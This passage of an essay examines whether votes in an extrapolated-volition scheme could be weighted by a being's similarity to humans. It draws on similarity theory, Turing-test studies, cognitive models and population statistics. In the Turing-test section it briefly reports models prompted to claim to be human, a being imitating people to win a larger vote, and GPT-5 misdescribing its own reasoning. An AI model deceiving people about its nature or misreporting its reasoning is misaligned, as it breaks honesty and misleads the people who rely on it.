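Surveys could show what the public thinks. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) showed 1,163 people in the United States descriptions of pairs of artificial beings and asked which being it would be more wrong to harm. The beings varied on 11 features, and each participant saw seven of them. The researchers varied the features at random, which let them estimate how much each one contributed to people's choices.

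All 11 features increased moral concern. Having a human-like body, expressing and recognising emotions, cooperating, and making moral judgements had some of the largest effects. These results would be a poor source of importances for $m$. A body is not part of psychology. Real humans are also often uncooperative, so people may want to protect a cooperative being because it is nice rather than because it is like them.

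### Why similarity is never neutral

A measure of similarity needs someone to judge which properties matter, whether that is the designer, experts or the public. Counting every property that two beings share would avoid this judgement, but it would not distinguish similar beings from dissimilar ones. The ugly duckling theorem, which Satosi Watanabe derived in 1969, implies that by such a count a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

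The proof is short for three beings, here the unmodified adult, the faithful upload and the language model. If we treat a property as a way of grouping them, each being either has it or doesn't, so there are $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ possible groupings.

| Who has the property | Example | Pairs that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Has feathers | None |
| Adult | Has living neurons | None |
| Upload | Is a copy of a particular person | None |
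| Model | Has never had a human childhood to remember | None |
| Adult and upload | Remembers a human childhood | Adult and upload |
| Adult and model | Is not a copy of a particular person | Adult and model |
| Upload and model | Runs on a computer | Upload and model |
| All three | Uses language | All three pairs |

Every pair shares exactly two groupings, the one that contains only that pair and the one that contains everybody. Changing the examples makes no difference, because the eight rows cover every possible grouping. With $n$ beings, any two share $2^{n-2}$ groupings, since each of the other $n - 2$ beings can be in or out.

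So one pair is more alike than another only if some groupings count for more than others. If remembering a human childhood counts three times, the adult and the upload score 4, and each of the other pairs scores 2. If running on a computer counts three times instead, the upload is more similar to the language model than to the person it copies.

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972) used the same arithmetic but left out the empty grouping. He then considered counting only important properties, but objected that importance is "a highly volatile matter" that changes with context and interest. At an airport, a spectator might group suitcases by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination, and none of them would be wrong about which suitcases are alike.

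One could reply that context also makes similarity usable. The pilot has a definite purpose, so weight is the right thing to compare. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) responds to an earlier argument that two things have no single degree of similarity, because the importance of a feature varies with the task. That argument still allows a good answer once somebody has specified the task, and deciding how much a being's wishes should count is such a task.

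Goodman also objects that once we say in what respect two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. Saying that two suitcases are similar in weighing 20 kilograms just means that both weigh 20 kilograms. Likewise, a designer who thinks a being should count because it can suffer could check whether it can suffer without measuring its resemblance to people. A combined score might still be useful if dozens of properties matter, but the designer would have to defend the importance of each one.

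### Which way the comparison runs

The distance between a being and the baseline is the same in both directions, but people's judgements of similarity often depend on which thing is compared to which. The psychologist Amos Tversky found this in experiments with Israeli students, reported in *Features of Similarity* (1977). Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Tversky then gave two groups of 77 students the same 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders. On average, they rated a less prominent country as more similar to a prominent one than the other way round.

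The effect also appeared in an experiment in which 32 people compared block letters that flashed on a screen for about a millisecond, so it isn't limited to countries or to wording. They mistook a letter for one that contained it, such as F for E, 17.1 percent of the time, and made the opposite mistake 12.4 percent of the time.

Tversky explains this by treating things as sets of features instead of points in space. One of the formulas, the ratio model, gives a number between 0 and 1, so it could serve as a definition of $m$. If $H$ is the set of human features, $X$ is the set of the being's features, and $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is, then

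$$m = \frac{f(X \cap H)}{f(X \cap H) + \alpha f(X - H) + \beta f(H - X)}$$

The top line measures the features that the being and humans share. The number $\alpha$ sets the penalty for features only the being has, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for features only humans have.

Suppose humans have 100 equally prominent features. A simple mind has 10 of them and nothing else, while an enhanced mind has all 100 and 300 more.

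| Penalties | Simple mind | Enhanced mind |
|---|---|---|
| Only for additions ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Only for gaps ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$) | 0.1 | 1 |
| For both ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 1$) | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The top row measures how much of the being is human, and it gives a full vote to a very simple mind. The middle row measures how much of a human is in the being, and it gives a full vote to a mind four times as rich as ours. Tversky's results suggest that when people judge how similar $a$ is to $b$, they give more weight to the distinctive features of $a$. People asked "How similar is this being to a human?" would therefore tend to rate simple minds as more similar than enhanced ones.

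Distances also obey a rule that ordinary similarity seems to break. If $a$ is close to $b$ and $b$ is close to $c$, then $a$ can't be very far from $c$. In Tversky's example, adapted from William James, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. A hybrid could likewise resemble other people in her feelings and a language model in how she calculates. A single distance that placed her close to both would have to place people and the language model closer together than they seem to be.

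### Five levels of similarity

A designer must also choose which features to compare. These could be what a being does, how it does it, what it feels and seeks, what it values now, or what it would value after extrapolation. The scores below are guesses, chosen so that each being's average matches its score among the six test beings.

| Level | How one might observe it | Upload | Human with engineered values | Language model |
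|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Conversation and tests | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Internal process | Brain scans, or inspection of the software | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Emotions and drives | Inference from behaviour and internal process | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Present values | Questions and choices | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Values after extrapolation | Only by running the extrapolation | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
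| Average | | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The upload scores the same at every level because it is a faithful copy, but the others' scores depend heavily on the level. The language model gets a much larger vote than the engineered human if only behaviour counts, and a much smaller one if only internal process counts.

The vote uses extrapolated values, so there is a case for comparing only those. They are the hardest to observe, since nobody has ever extrapolated a volition, and present values may be a poor guide to them. Fred, the man in Yudkowsky's example who plans to kill Steve out of hatred, has values that are far from ordinary today but might be close to ordinary if he hated less. Two beings that agree about everything today could also come to disagree as they learned more, particularly if they agreed for different reasons. The AI would also have to fully extrapolate a being's values before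 deciding how much they should count.

### Passing for human

Existing tests mostly measure behaviour. In the best known, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that language models could pass it. Their judges chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to adopt a particular personality, 73 percent of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, was picked 56 percent of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent. According to *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026), GPT-5 also passed in the version of the study published in a journal in May 2026.

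Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, point out that the models passed only with an elaborate prompt that the researchers had written. For their own test, in Finnish, they asked a model to write the prompt. The prompt instructed ChatGPT 5.2 to act like a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35, to occasionally forget details and contradict itself, and to say it was human if anyone asked.

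Of the 36 final verdicts, a small sample, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. In 23 interim assessments, the judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and only two of those assessments were correct.

In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones describes the test as "a game about lying for the models". A student who mentions a bad week at work is usually reporting one, while a model says the same thing because it was instructed to seem human. A being could also imitate people to gain a larger vote. In either case, a high score for behaviour reveals little about motives. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. Later models may well talk about fear more convincingly without feeling any.

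Even when similarity is measured by behaviour alone, the score depends on the judge. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how different human and AI texts are from how well a judge can tell them apart. People and GPT models answered questions about short stories involving lies, irony or misunderstandings, and the researchers kept only correct answers. Each of 3,824 human judges then read one story with one human answer and one AI answer. Half the judges had to identify the human answer, and the other half had to identify the AI answer.

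The table shows the judges' sensitivity, where 0 means guessing and higher numbers mean better discrimination. The last column shows how often a simple statistical model identified the source from 12 features of the text.

| AI that wrote the answers | Human judges | AI judges | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.36 finding the AI, 1.10 finding the human | 0.79 and −1.11 | 98.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.77 finding the AI, 0.27 finding the human | 2.09 and 2.01 | 92.5% |

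The AI judges were the same model that had written the answers. GPT-4's negative score means that it usually picked the wrong answer when asked to find the human one. Human judges could barely recognise the human answer when the other was GPT-5's, yet a statistical model could still separate the texts easily. A designer would therefore conclude that GPT-5 was nearly human at this task if they relied on people's impressions, but clearly different if they relied on the statistical model. Neither conclusion is much use for setting votes. GPT-5's most informative differences included denser punctuation and fewer typing errors, and careful punctuation should not reduce anyone's vote.

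AI judges do not always do this well. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogues, nine AI models were right 45 percent of the time on average, compared with 73 percent for people. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports a study in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. GPT-5's task was easier in one respect, because it could compare two answers to the same question side by side.

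A broader range of tasks would help. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, compared 636 people with 37 AI systems on three language tasks and three vision tasks, including word association and predicting where people look. With 72,191 tests and 1,916 human judges, the study samples behaviour much better than a five-minute chat does, but it still samples only behaviour.

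Asking a system about its inner workings does not reliably overcome this limit. Zhao and colleagues also asked judges to explain their choices, then compared the explanations with the features that predicted those choices. GPT-5 named many of the right features but often misdescribed how it used them. For example, it reported treating detail as a sign of AI when it had actually treated it as a sign of a human. People described their own judgements more accurately, though far from perfectly.

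### Predicting human choices

A system can also resemble people by predicting what they will do. In *Centaur* (2024, final version 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, was better than specialised models of particular tasks at predicting the choices of people whose data it had not seen. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) notes that this also held for some kinds of task missing from Centaur's training.

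Binz and colleagues consider Centaur a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur's internal representations seemed to move closer to human patterns during training, but questions whether reproducing people's behaviour shows that a model shares the mechanisms behind it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) is about "the limits of prediction as explanation" in cognitive science, according to its subtitle.

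A later method gives the critics some support. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, which uses a language model with no further training on human choices to write models of cognition as readable computer code. These programs predicted people's behaviour as well as Centaur did, or better. They work very differently from a network with 70 billion adjustable numbers, so the internal process of at least one of the two must be less human than its predictions suggest.

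Other successors use different data. Be.FM draws on behavioural science literature, Socrates on large social surveys that record who the respondents were, and HumanLLM on social media. Their aims range from matching the spread of answers in a whole population to predicting what one individual will do. More data of these kinds should improve predictions and would cover more of people's values than laboratory games do.

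But predicting a choice is different from wanting to make it. A detective can predict a thief's next burglary without wanting to steal. Centaur predicts the choices of people who avoid risks and people who seek them, and it can't share the preferences of both. When it predicts that someone will take a gamble, it wins no money if the gamble pays off. This difference is crucial for a vote, because the AI would extrapolate what Centaur wants, if it wants anything, rather than what the people in Psych-101 wanted.

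### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what it causes. Fear, for example, is whatever state responds to danger, draws attention to it and makes a creature try to escape. On this view, a machine with a state that had exactly that role would be afraid, and it would make no sense to say that the state had the whole role of fear but the machine lacked the motive to escape.

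This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine could never share our motives, but it doesn't show that Centaur or a chatbot in a Turing test already shares them. The role of fear includes what the system would do in every situation, even when no judge is watching or when escape would mean giving something up, and how its internal states relate to each other. A five-minute conversation tests a tiny part of that. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons also assumes that the silicon copy matches the brain's organisation in fine detail, not just its conversation. A functionalist designer would therefore have good reason to examine internal process as well as behaviour.

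To predict a frightened person accurately in enough situations, a system might need internal states that interact as the person's fear, hopes and beliefs do. A functionalist could then say that the prediction contains real fear. If so, the fear would seem to belong to the simulated person, and the system might simulate somebody calm a moment later. The AI would have to decide whether to extrapolate the system, each person it simulates, or none of them, and it couldn't decide this from a similarity score for the whole system.

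## Which humans should serve as the baseline?

A similarity score requires choosing which humans to compare a being with. In 2010 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, explained why that choice matters in a comment under his post *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*. A reader had asked why Yudkowsky's AI should extrapolate the wishes of only existing humans rather than all possible humans. Dai replied that including all possible humans would require a definition that distinguishes human minds from other possible minds. Designers could pick a prototype and count any mind close enough to it as human, but he argued that the combined volition would then depend entirely on the prototype. Designers free to pick any prototype might as well tell the AI to follow their own wishes.

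Dai pointed out that anyone who can add people can move the average of all existing people, for example by making a trillion copies of himself. This makes the average a less neutral prototype than it looks. Newcomers can also move it without meaning to. If they make up a tenth of the population and differ from everyone else by 2 standard deviations on some trait, the average moves by 0.2 standard deviations.

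Yudkowsky mentions a prototype only as a fallback. If humanity's real volition turned out badly, the programmers might extrapolate "an idealized generic human" or an imaginary civilisation of genetically diverse people. The civilisation keeps some of the variety that a single prototype leaves out.

A designer who wants to use real people as the baseline could choose the average person, the person whom the being most resembles, the whole range of human variation, or the typical distance between a person and the average.

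### Nobody is close to the average

Suppose 100 unrelated traits each follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations from the human average. Without the importances in the earlier distance formula, $D^2$ is the sum of the 100 squared differences. Each squared difference averages 1 across people, so $D^2$ averages 100 and a typical person lies about 10 units from the average. About 95 percent of people lie between 8.6 and 11.4 units away. To be much closer, someone would have to be nearly average on all 100 traits. Even the closest of 8 billion people would be about 6 units away.

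Now suppose that weight falls with distance from the average:

$$w = e^{-D^2/200}$$

A typical person scores 0.61, and the most average person alive scores about 0.84. An artificial being built to be exactly average scores 1, so its vote counts about 1.6 times as much as a typical person's. The gentler curve from the earlier similarity score would narrow the gap by giving a typical person 0.95. But no human has ever been exactly average, so any score that falls with distance from the average will rank the artificial being above every real human.

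The US Air Force found the same thing when it measured bodies. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) looked for average men among 4,063 flying personnel, using ten measurements that matter for clothing. He defined "average" generously, as within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which covers the middle 25 to 30 percent of men on most measurements. He then applied the measurements one after another, each time keeping only the men who fell within the average range.

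| Measurement added | Men still average on everything |
|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 |
| Sleeve length | 143 |
| Crotch height | 73 |
| Torso circumference | 28 |
| Hip circumference | 12 |
| Neck circumference | 6 |
| Waist circumference | 3 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 |
| Crotch length | 0 |

Body measurements are related, since tall men tend to have long arms and legs, so the number of men still passing fell more slowly with each measurement. 73 men passed the first four, but only about 22 would have if the measurements had been unrelated. Daniels also checked 100 measurements of one of the two men who got as far as the ninth, and only 62 were in the middle 40 percent of the population. Psychological traits are related too, so real people would be somewhat less spread out than the 100-trait model implies, but nobody would be average on every trait in a long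 enough list.

### Scoring by typical distance

Machine-learning researchers have a fix for this. Generative models learn from examples to produce new ones, and researchers can also use them to estimate how probable a given picture is. One model, trained on photographs of things like frogs, ships and trucks, assigned a higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to its own training photographs, yet it never produced anything that looked like a house number. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that samples from a distribution can fall away from its peak. For example, if every pixel varies randomly around mid-grey, the most probable picture is plain grey, but a random picture will almost never look plain grey.

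Their test asks whether an input is about as probable as real examples usually are, and it rejects inputs that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. For the 100 traits, that means checking whether $D$ is close to 10. A designer could turn this into a score:

$$w = e^{-(D-10)^2/50}$$

A typical person now scores 1, and about 95 percent of people score at least 0.96. A being at the exact average scores 0.14, the same as a being 20 units away. In Daniels's terms, people are normally unusual in some ways, so this score is low for anyone who isn't.

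### The nearest human and the human range

Comparing a being with the surveyed person it most resembles protects unusual people, because everyone in the survey is at distance 0 from themselves. A faithful upload of a surveyed person would also get full weight. The method works less well for anyone the survey missed, such as a child who grew up after it ended. Even with 8 billion people in the survey, that child's closest match would typically be about 9 units away. The being at the exact average has a match about 6 units away, so it would again get a larger vote than the child.

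A commenter under Dai's post suggested finding the "boundary humans" and including every possible mind between them. Extra copies of someone already inside the boundary wouldn't move it. But the designer has to define "between." If a being only has to fall between the human extremes on each trait separately, the test is far too easy to pass. Among 8 billion people, the extremes are about 6.3 standard deviations from the average, so a being 6 standard deviations above average on all 100 traits would pass, even though its overall distance from the average would be 60.

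A stricter test would accept a being only if its traits are a blend, or weighted average, of those of existing people. This turns out to be far too hard. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball with $d$ dimensions. When $d$ is large, a new point will probably be a blend of the earlier ones only if there are more than

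$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

of them. With 100 traits that comes to about 11 trillion people, or 1,400 times the present population. Nearly every new human would therefore fall outside the human range, while the exactly average being, as a blend of everybody, would be inside it. With 60 traits the formula requires only 18 million people. It is a rough guide, because real traits aren't spread evenly through a ball, but it shows that the length of the list can decide whether newborn humans count as human. Balestriero and colleagues found a similar pattern in a collection of over a million photographs. When they described each photograph with 10 numbers, at least 81 percent of new photographs were blends of the old ones, but with 30 numbers at most 22 percent were.

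The table compares the options in the 100-trait model. The nearest-human column applies the curve $e^{-D^2/200}$ to the distance from the closest surveyed person, and the range column uses the stricter test.

| Being | Average | Nearest human | Inside the range? | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person missing from the survey | 0.61 | 0.67 | No | 1 |
| Being at the exact average | 1 | 0.84 | Yes | 0.14 |
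| Being 10 standard deviations above average in fearfulness, average otherwise | 0.61 | 0.67 | No | 1 |
| Being 20 units from the average | 0.14 | 0.26 | No | 0.14 |

Only typical distance ranks the ordinary person above the artificial average. But it also gives the impossibly fearful being a perfect score, because it measures only the total distance, not how much each trait contributes. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) describe a similar failure in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*. If the first two numbers in a list are suitably chosen and the rest repeat them, the total distance is right even though the list looks nothing like a random one. The researchers add a test for patterns among the numbers. For minds, a designer could at least combine typical distance with a check that each trait lies between the human extremes, which would catch the fearful being.

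Typicality also depends on how the designer records the traits. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that rewriting the same information in another form can make any point look as probable or improbable as one likes. If the designer recorded the 100 traits as percentiles instead of standard deviations, people would be spread evenly over all the possible combinations. No combination would be more probable than another, so the test used by Nalisnick and colleagues would accept all of them, including the being at the 50th percentile on everything. Typical distance is still the best of these baselines, but it needs a separate argument for the scale used for each trait.

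### Variation between societies

The calculations so far assume that we have measured all of humanity. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) cites an analysis of leading psychology journals in which 96 percent of participants came from Western industrialised countries, home to 12 percent of the world's population. Human averages calculated from those experiments would mostly describe Westerners, and often American students.

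The bias affects even findings about perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers from the Kalahari were practically unaffected. In an experiment where one player divides money with a stranger who has no say, Americans offered nearly twice as much as the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia. Henrich and colleagues remark that the Tsimane are about as representative of humanity as Americans are, but at the opposite end of the range.

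They still expect people everywhere to share much of their psychology. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, also warn that people in different societies may play such games differently because they interpret the situation differently, even if their psychology is not deeply different. This objection to the money experiments is reasonable, but it is harder to apply to the lines.

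*Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) measures the cultural distance between countries using World Values Survey answers from 170,247 participants in 80 countries. Its statistic, which biologists use to compare the genes of two populations, is the share of the variation in answers that lies between two countries rather than within them. It is 0 if the two countries give the same mix of answers and 1 if everyone in one disagrees with everyone in the other. It is 0.04 if 60 percent say yes to a yes-or-no question in one country and 40 percent do in another of equal size.

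| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| Nigeria | 0.130 | 0.222 |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Vietnam is the fourth most distant country from the United States and the closest to China, so a Vietnamese person might score low against an American baseline and high against a Chinese one. Two countries can also be equally far from a baseline but very different from each other. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States, but the distance between them is 0.261, more than between the United States and any country in the survey. Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, reproduced the American and Chinese scales with a different method, which trains a program to predict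 each participant's country. They used the same survey, so their result supports the calculation more than the data.

These are differences between populations, but most variation is among people in the same country. Even for the United States and Egypt, over three quarters of the variation is within the two countries. But small average differences can add up when millions of people have votes. Suppose the designer takes the baseline from one society, and another society's averages differ by half a standard deviation on each of the 100 traits. For a typical member of the other society, $D^2$ rises from 100 to 125, and $w = e^{-D^2/200}$ falls from 0.61 to 0.54. If 100 million people live there, they lose as much influence as if 12 million of them had no vote.

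A worldwide sample would be fairer, though it would still describe some places better than others. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that the average distance between regions was 0.01 in the United States, 0.05 in China, 0.09 in the European Union and 0.11 in India. The designer would also have to count either every person equally, which pulls the average towards large countries, or every country equally, which gives someone in Andorra far more influence than someone in India.

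### People who would lose weight

Societies differ from one another much less than an ordinary adult differs from an infant or a person with advanced dementia. The profiles below are invented, and each person is ordinary in every trait not mentioned.

| Person | $D$ | Weight by distance from the average | Weight by typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | 10 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Autistic adult, 2 standard deviations from average on 15 traits | 12 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
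| Adult with dementia, 3 standard deviations below average on 20 traits | 16 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Infant, 4 standard deviations below average on 80 traits | 36 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

Someone with a severe cognitive disability might score like the person with dementia, or lower. Typical distance removes most of the autistic person's penalty, but the person with dementia still loses half a vote and the infant loses a whole vote. Under Yudkowsky's default, all of them count fully. The most serious objection to weighting votes by similarity is probably that it would take votes from people whom hardly anyone would agree to exclude.

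A defender could reply that the AI should extrapolate first and measure similarity afterwards. That might work for someone with dementia, whose earlier self had opinions the AI could use. It is less clear that it would work for someone disabled from birth, since nobody knows which of many possible healthy people they would have been. For autistic people, the reply may be worse than the problem, because many of them see autism as part of who they are, and an extrapolation that made them more typical would replace their wishes with somebody else's.

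Another option is to compare people only with others like them. Infants and people with dementia would then score well, but if every group can have its own baseline, so would language models. The designer would need a rule for which groups deserve a baseline, and that rule would then determine how human a being is, which was the purpose of the similarity score.

The designer could also give every living human a weight of 1 and apply the metric only to other beings. This protects everyone in the table, and most people would probably want it. But it is hard to reconcile with Bostrom and Shulman's principle that beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status. A conscious upload of the person with dementia would get 0.27 of a vote, while the person would get a whole one. The exemption also implies that something other than similarity gives humans their votes.

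Yudkowsky worries about super-infants, but he is not confident that a mind's strangeness should count against it. He imagines a much later civilisation, used to far stranger minds, asking "who are you to judge their choice?" Using a similarity metric would settle part of that question in advance, because unusual minds would have less say in the answer.

### Counting the majority twice

Relying on a majority becomes more dangerous if the weights themselves depend on agreement. Suppose 60 people support a plan and 40 oppose it, and the designer weights each person by the share of people who agree with them. Each supporter gets 0.6 and each opponent gets 0.4. The supporters' total is $60 \times 0.6 = 36$ and the opponents' is $40 \times 0.4 = 16$, so a 60/40 split becomes about 69/31. The size of the majority counts once in the number of votes and again in the weight of each vote. If the majority's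 share is $p$, its share after weighting is

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

A 51/49 split barely changes, becoming 52/48, but 80/20 becomes 94/6.

As in the earlier example of six mild supporters and four strong opponents, this can reverse a decision when the minority cares more.

The effect also grows if the process repeats, which could happen because Yudkowsky's first procedure may rewrite itself. If the AI used each round's weighted result to set the next round's weights, the supporters' share would rise from 60 percent to 69, 77 and 84, and eventually approach 100, without anyone changing their mind.

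An ordinary vote already reflects how many people hold a view. This weakens the argument that agreement weights are justified because widely shared views are more likely to be right.

A similarity score that covers many features would usually have a weaker effect. If the disputed question is one of the 100 traits and $w = e^{-D^2/200}$, the majority's share rises only from 60 to 60.1 percent. If the same two groups disagree about 50 of the traits, it rises to about 65 percent. Correcting for overlap between traits, as the Mahalanobis distance does, would undo much of that increase by counting the 50 disagreements as little more than one. The simplest remedy is to leave values out of the score.

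### A baseline that moves

Even a baseline that suits everyone now alive will become outdated. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, he writes, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage. If designers in 1800 had fixed a baseline that included values, they would have given less weight to most people alive today, partly because of moral progress since then.

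The loss could build up quickly. If the average on each of the 100 traits moved by 0.2 standard deviations per generation, always in the same direction, a typical person's score against the original average, $w = e^{-D^2/200}$, would fall from 0.61 to 0.37 after five generations and to 0.08 after ten.

Updating the baseline avoids this but lets newcomers change what counts as human. Suppose hybrids differ from unmodified people by 2 standard deviations on 50 of the traits. While hybrids are rare, a typical hybrid scores 0.22 and a typical unmodified person scores 0.61. Once hybrids are 90 percent of the population and the designer recalculates the average, hybrids score 0.60 and unmodified people score 0.27, so unmodified people lose more than half their weight even though they haven't changed.

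The choice of date also favors some groups over others. In the discussion under *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, one commenter considered using the population of the year 2000, but asked why that would be fair to groups that had grown less than others since 1900. The same question applies to any earlier date. Another commenter proposed ignoring any change in numbers that somebody caused on purpose, and someone replied that nobody plans to add back the Carthaginians whom Rome wiped out.

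If the AI will extrapolate humanity only once, and soon, the present population is a reasonable baseline, because the average person will hardly change before then. If the base stays open for centuries, as Moret wants, the designer has to choose between a fixed baseline and one that changes with the population. Ordinary people will gradually become less like a fixed baseline, but a changing one may become too different from people who remain unmodified.

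## Where do small changes cause large jumps in weight?

A drifting baseline would change people's weights over generations, but a single operation or rule change could change a person's weight in an afternoon. A discontinuity is a large change in weight caused by a small change in the being. If surgeons are replacing a woman's neurons and she loses her vote when they replace the 43-billionth, she can reasonably ask why that neuron mattered and the one before it didn't.

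Her question is a version of the sorites paradox, which historians usually credit to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. Repeating that step leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), a word is open to this argument if we can arrange cases in a series where neighbours differ only slightly, but the word is true of the first case and false of the last. "Human" seems to be such a word if the series runs from an ordinary adult to a computer.

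### Parfit's three spectra

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, used three series of this kind to ask when a person stops existing.

In the psychological spectrum, a surgeon has many switches, each of which replaces a few of Parfit's memories with Napoleon's and makes his character slightly more like Napoleon's. After the surgeon flips a few, Parfit is still himself, with some odd delusions, but once all of them are flipped, the person in his body is psychologically exactly like Napoleon.

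In the physical spectrum, scientists replace a different share of a man's cells with exact duplicates in each case, such as 1 percent, 50 percent or 99 percent. At the far end, they destroy his brain and body and build a replica out of new organic matter. The person who wakes up is always just like him, with no change in psychology.

Parfit's combined spectrum changes both body and mind. Each case replaces more of his cells with copies of Greta Garbo's, so the resulting person has a little less of his body and mind and a little more of hers, until nothing of him is left.

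Parfit thinks the combined spectrum leaves two options. One is that there is a sharp line, so that a few cells make the difference between life and death, although nobody could ever find out which cells. The other is that the question "Would that person be me?" has no answer in the middle cases. Parfit prefers the second. He argues that once we know how many cells and memories remain, we know everything there is to know. We may still draw a line, as we might decide to call ten grains a heap and nine not. But the choice would be arbitrary, so it couldn't make one case as good as ordinary survival and the next as bad as death. The same reasoning counts against any rule that takes away a being's whole vote because of a difference of one neuron.

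Parfit's question is about identity, though, which neither metric measures, so the weight hardly changes as one voter turns into another. Napoleon and Garbo were both human, and if cells from any human count, $s$ stays at 1 across the whole combined spectrum. The person at each end has an ordinary $m$. The person in the middle might score higher, because a blend of two people's traits is usually closer to the average than either person. With the earlier curve $m = e^{-D^2/20}$, a typical person has $D^2 = 1$ and scores 0.95, while an even blend of two unrelated people has $D^2 = 0.5$ and scores 0.98.

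A change affects the weight only if the new parts are artificial or the new values are unusual. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) gives an example of the first kind, a "hemisphere upgrade" that replaces half of a brain with silicon circuits.

### Four changes to one person

The table follows an unmodified adult through four changes. The scores are illustrative and are based on counting one artificial unit as equal to one neuron and using the same curve for $m$. The third change has two rows because the result depends on whether the device counts as part of her.

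| Change | $s$ at start | $s$ midway | $s$ at end | $m$ at start | $m$ midway | $m$ at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron-by-neuron replacement, function preserved | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Destructive scan and copy | 1 | Undefined | 0 | 0.95 | Undefined | 0.95 |
| Memory moved to a device that counts as part of her | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Memory moved to a device that counts as a tool | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
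| New values, same tissue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

**Neuron-by-neuron replacement.** *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes a possible method in which a tiny robot attaches itself to a neuron, learns to simulate it, takes its place and moves on to the next. Each replacement lowers $s$ by one part in 86 billion, so no single step makes a noticeable difference to her weight. But a smooth decline can still be very steep. If the designer counted operations instead, and each artificial unit performed 100 times as many as the neuron it replaced, $s$ would fall to 0.50 after the first 1 percent of her neurons and to 0.01 by the halfway point.

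**Scan and copy.** In the destructive version Chalmers describes, technicians freeze the brain, record its structure layer by layer and load the result into a computer. Partway through, the tissue has stopped working and the program hasn't started, so $B$ and $A$ are both zero and $s = B/(B+A)$ is $0/0$. There is also no working mind to compare with anyone else's. Yudkowsky's default has no such gap, since it gives full weight to cryonics patients whom doctors could revive.

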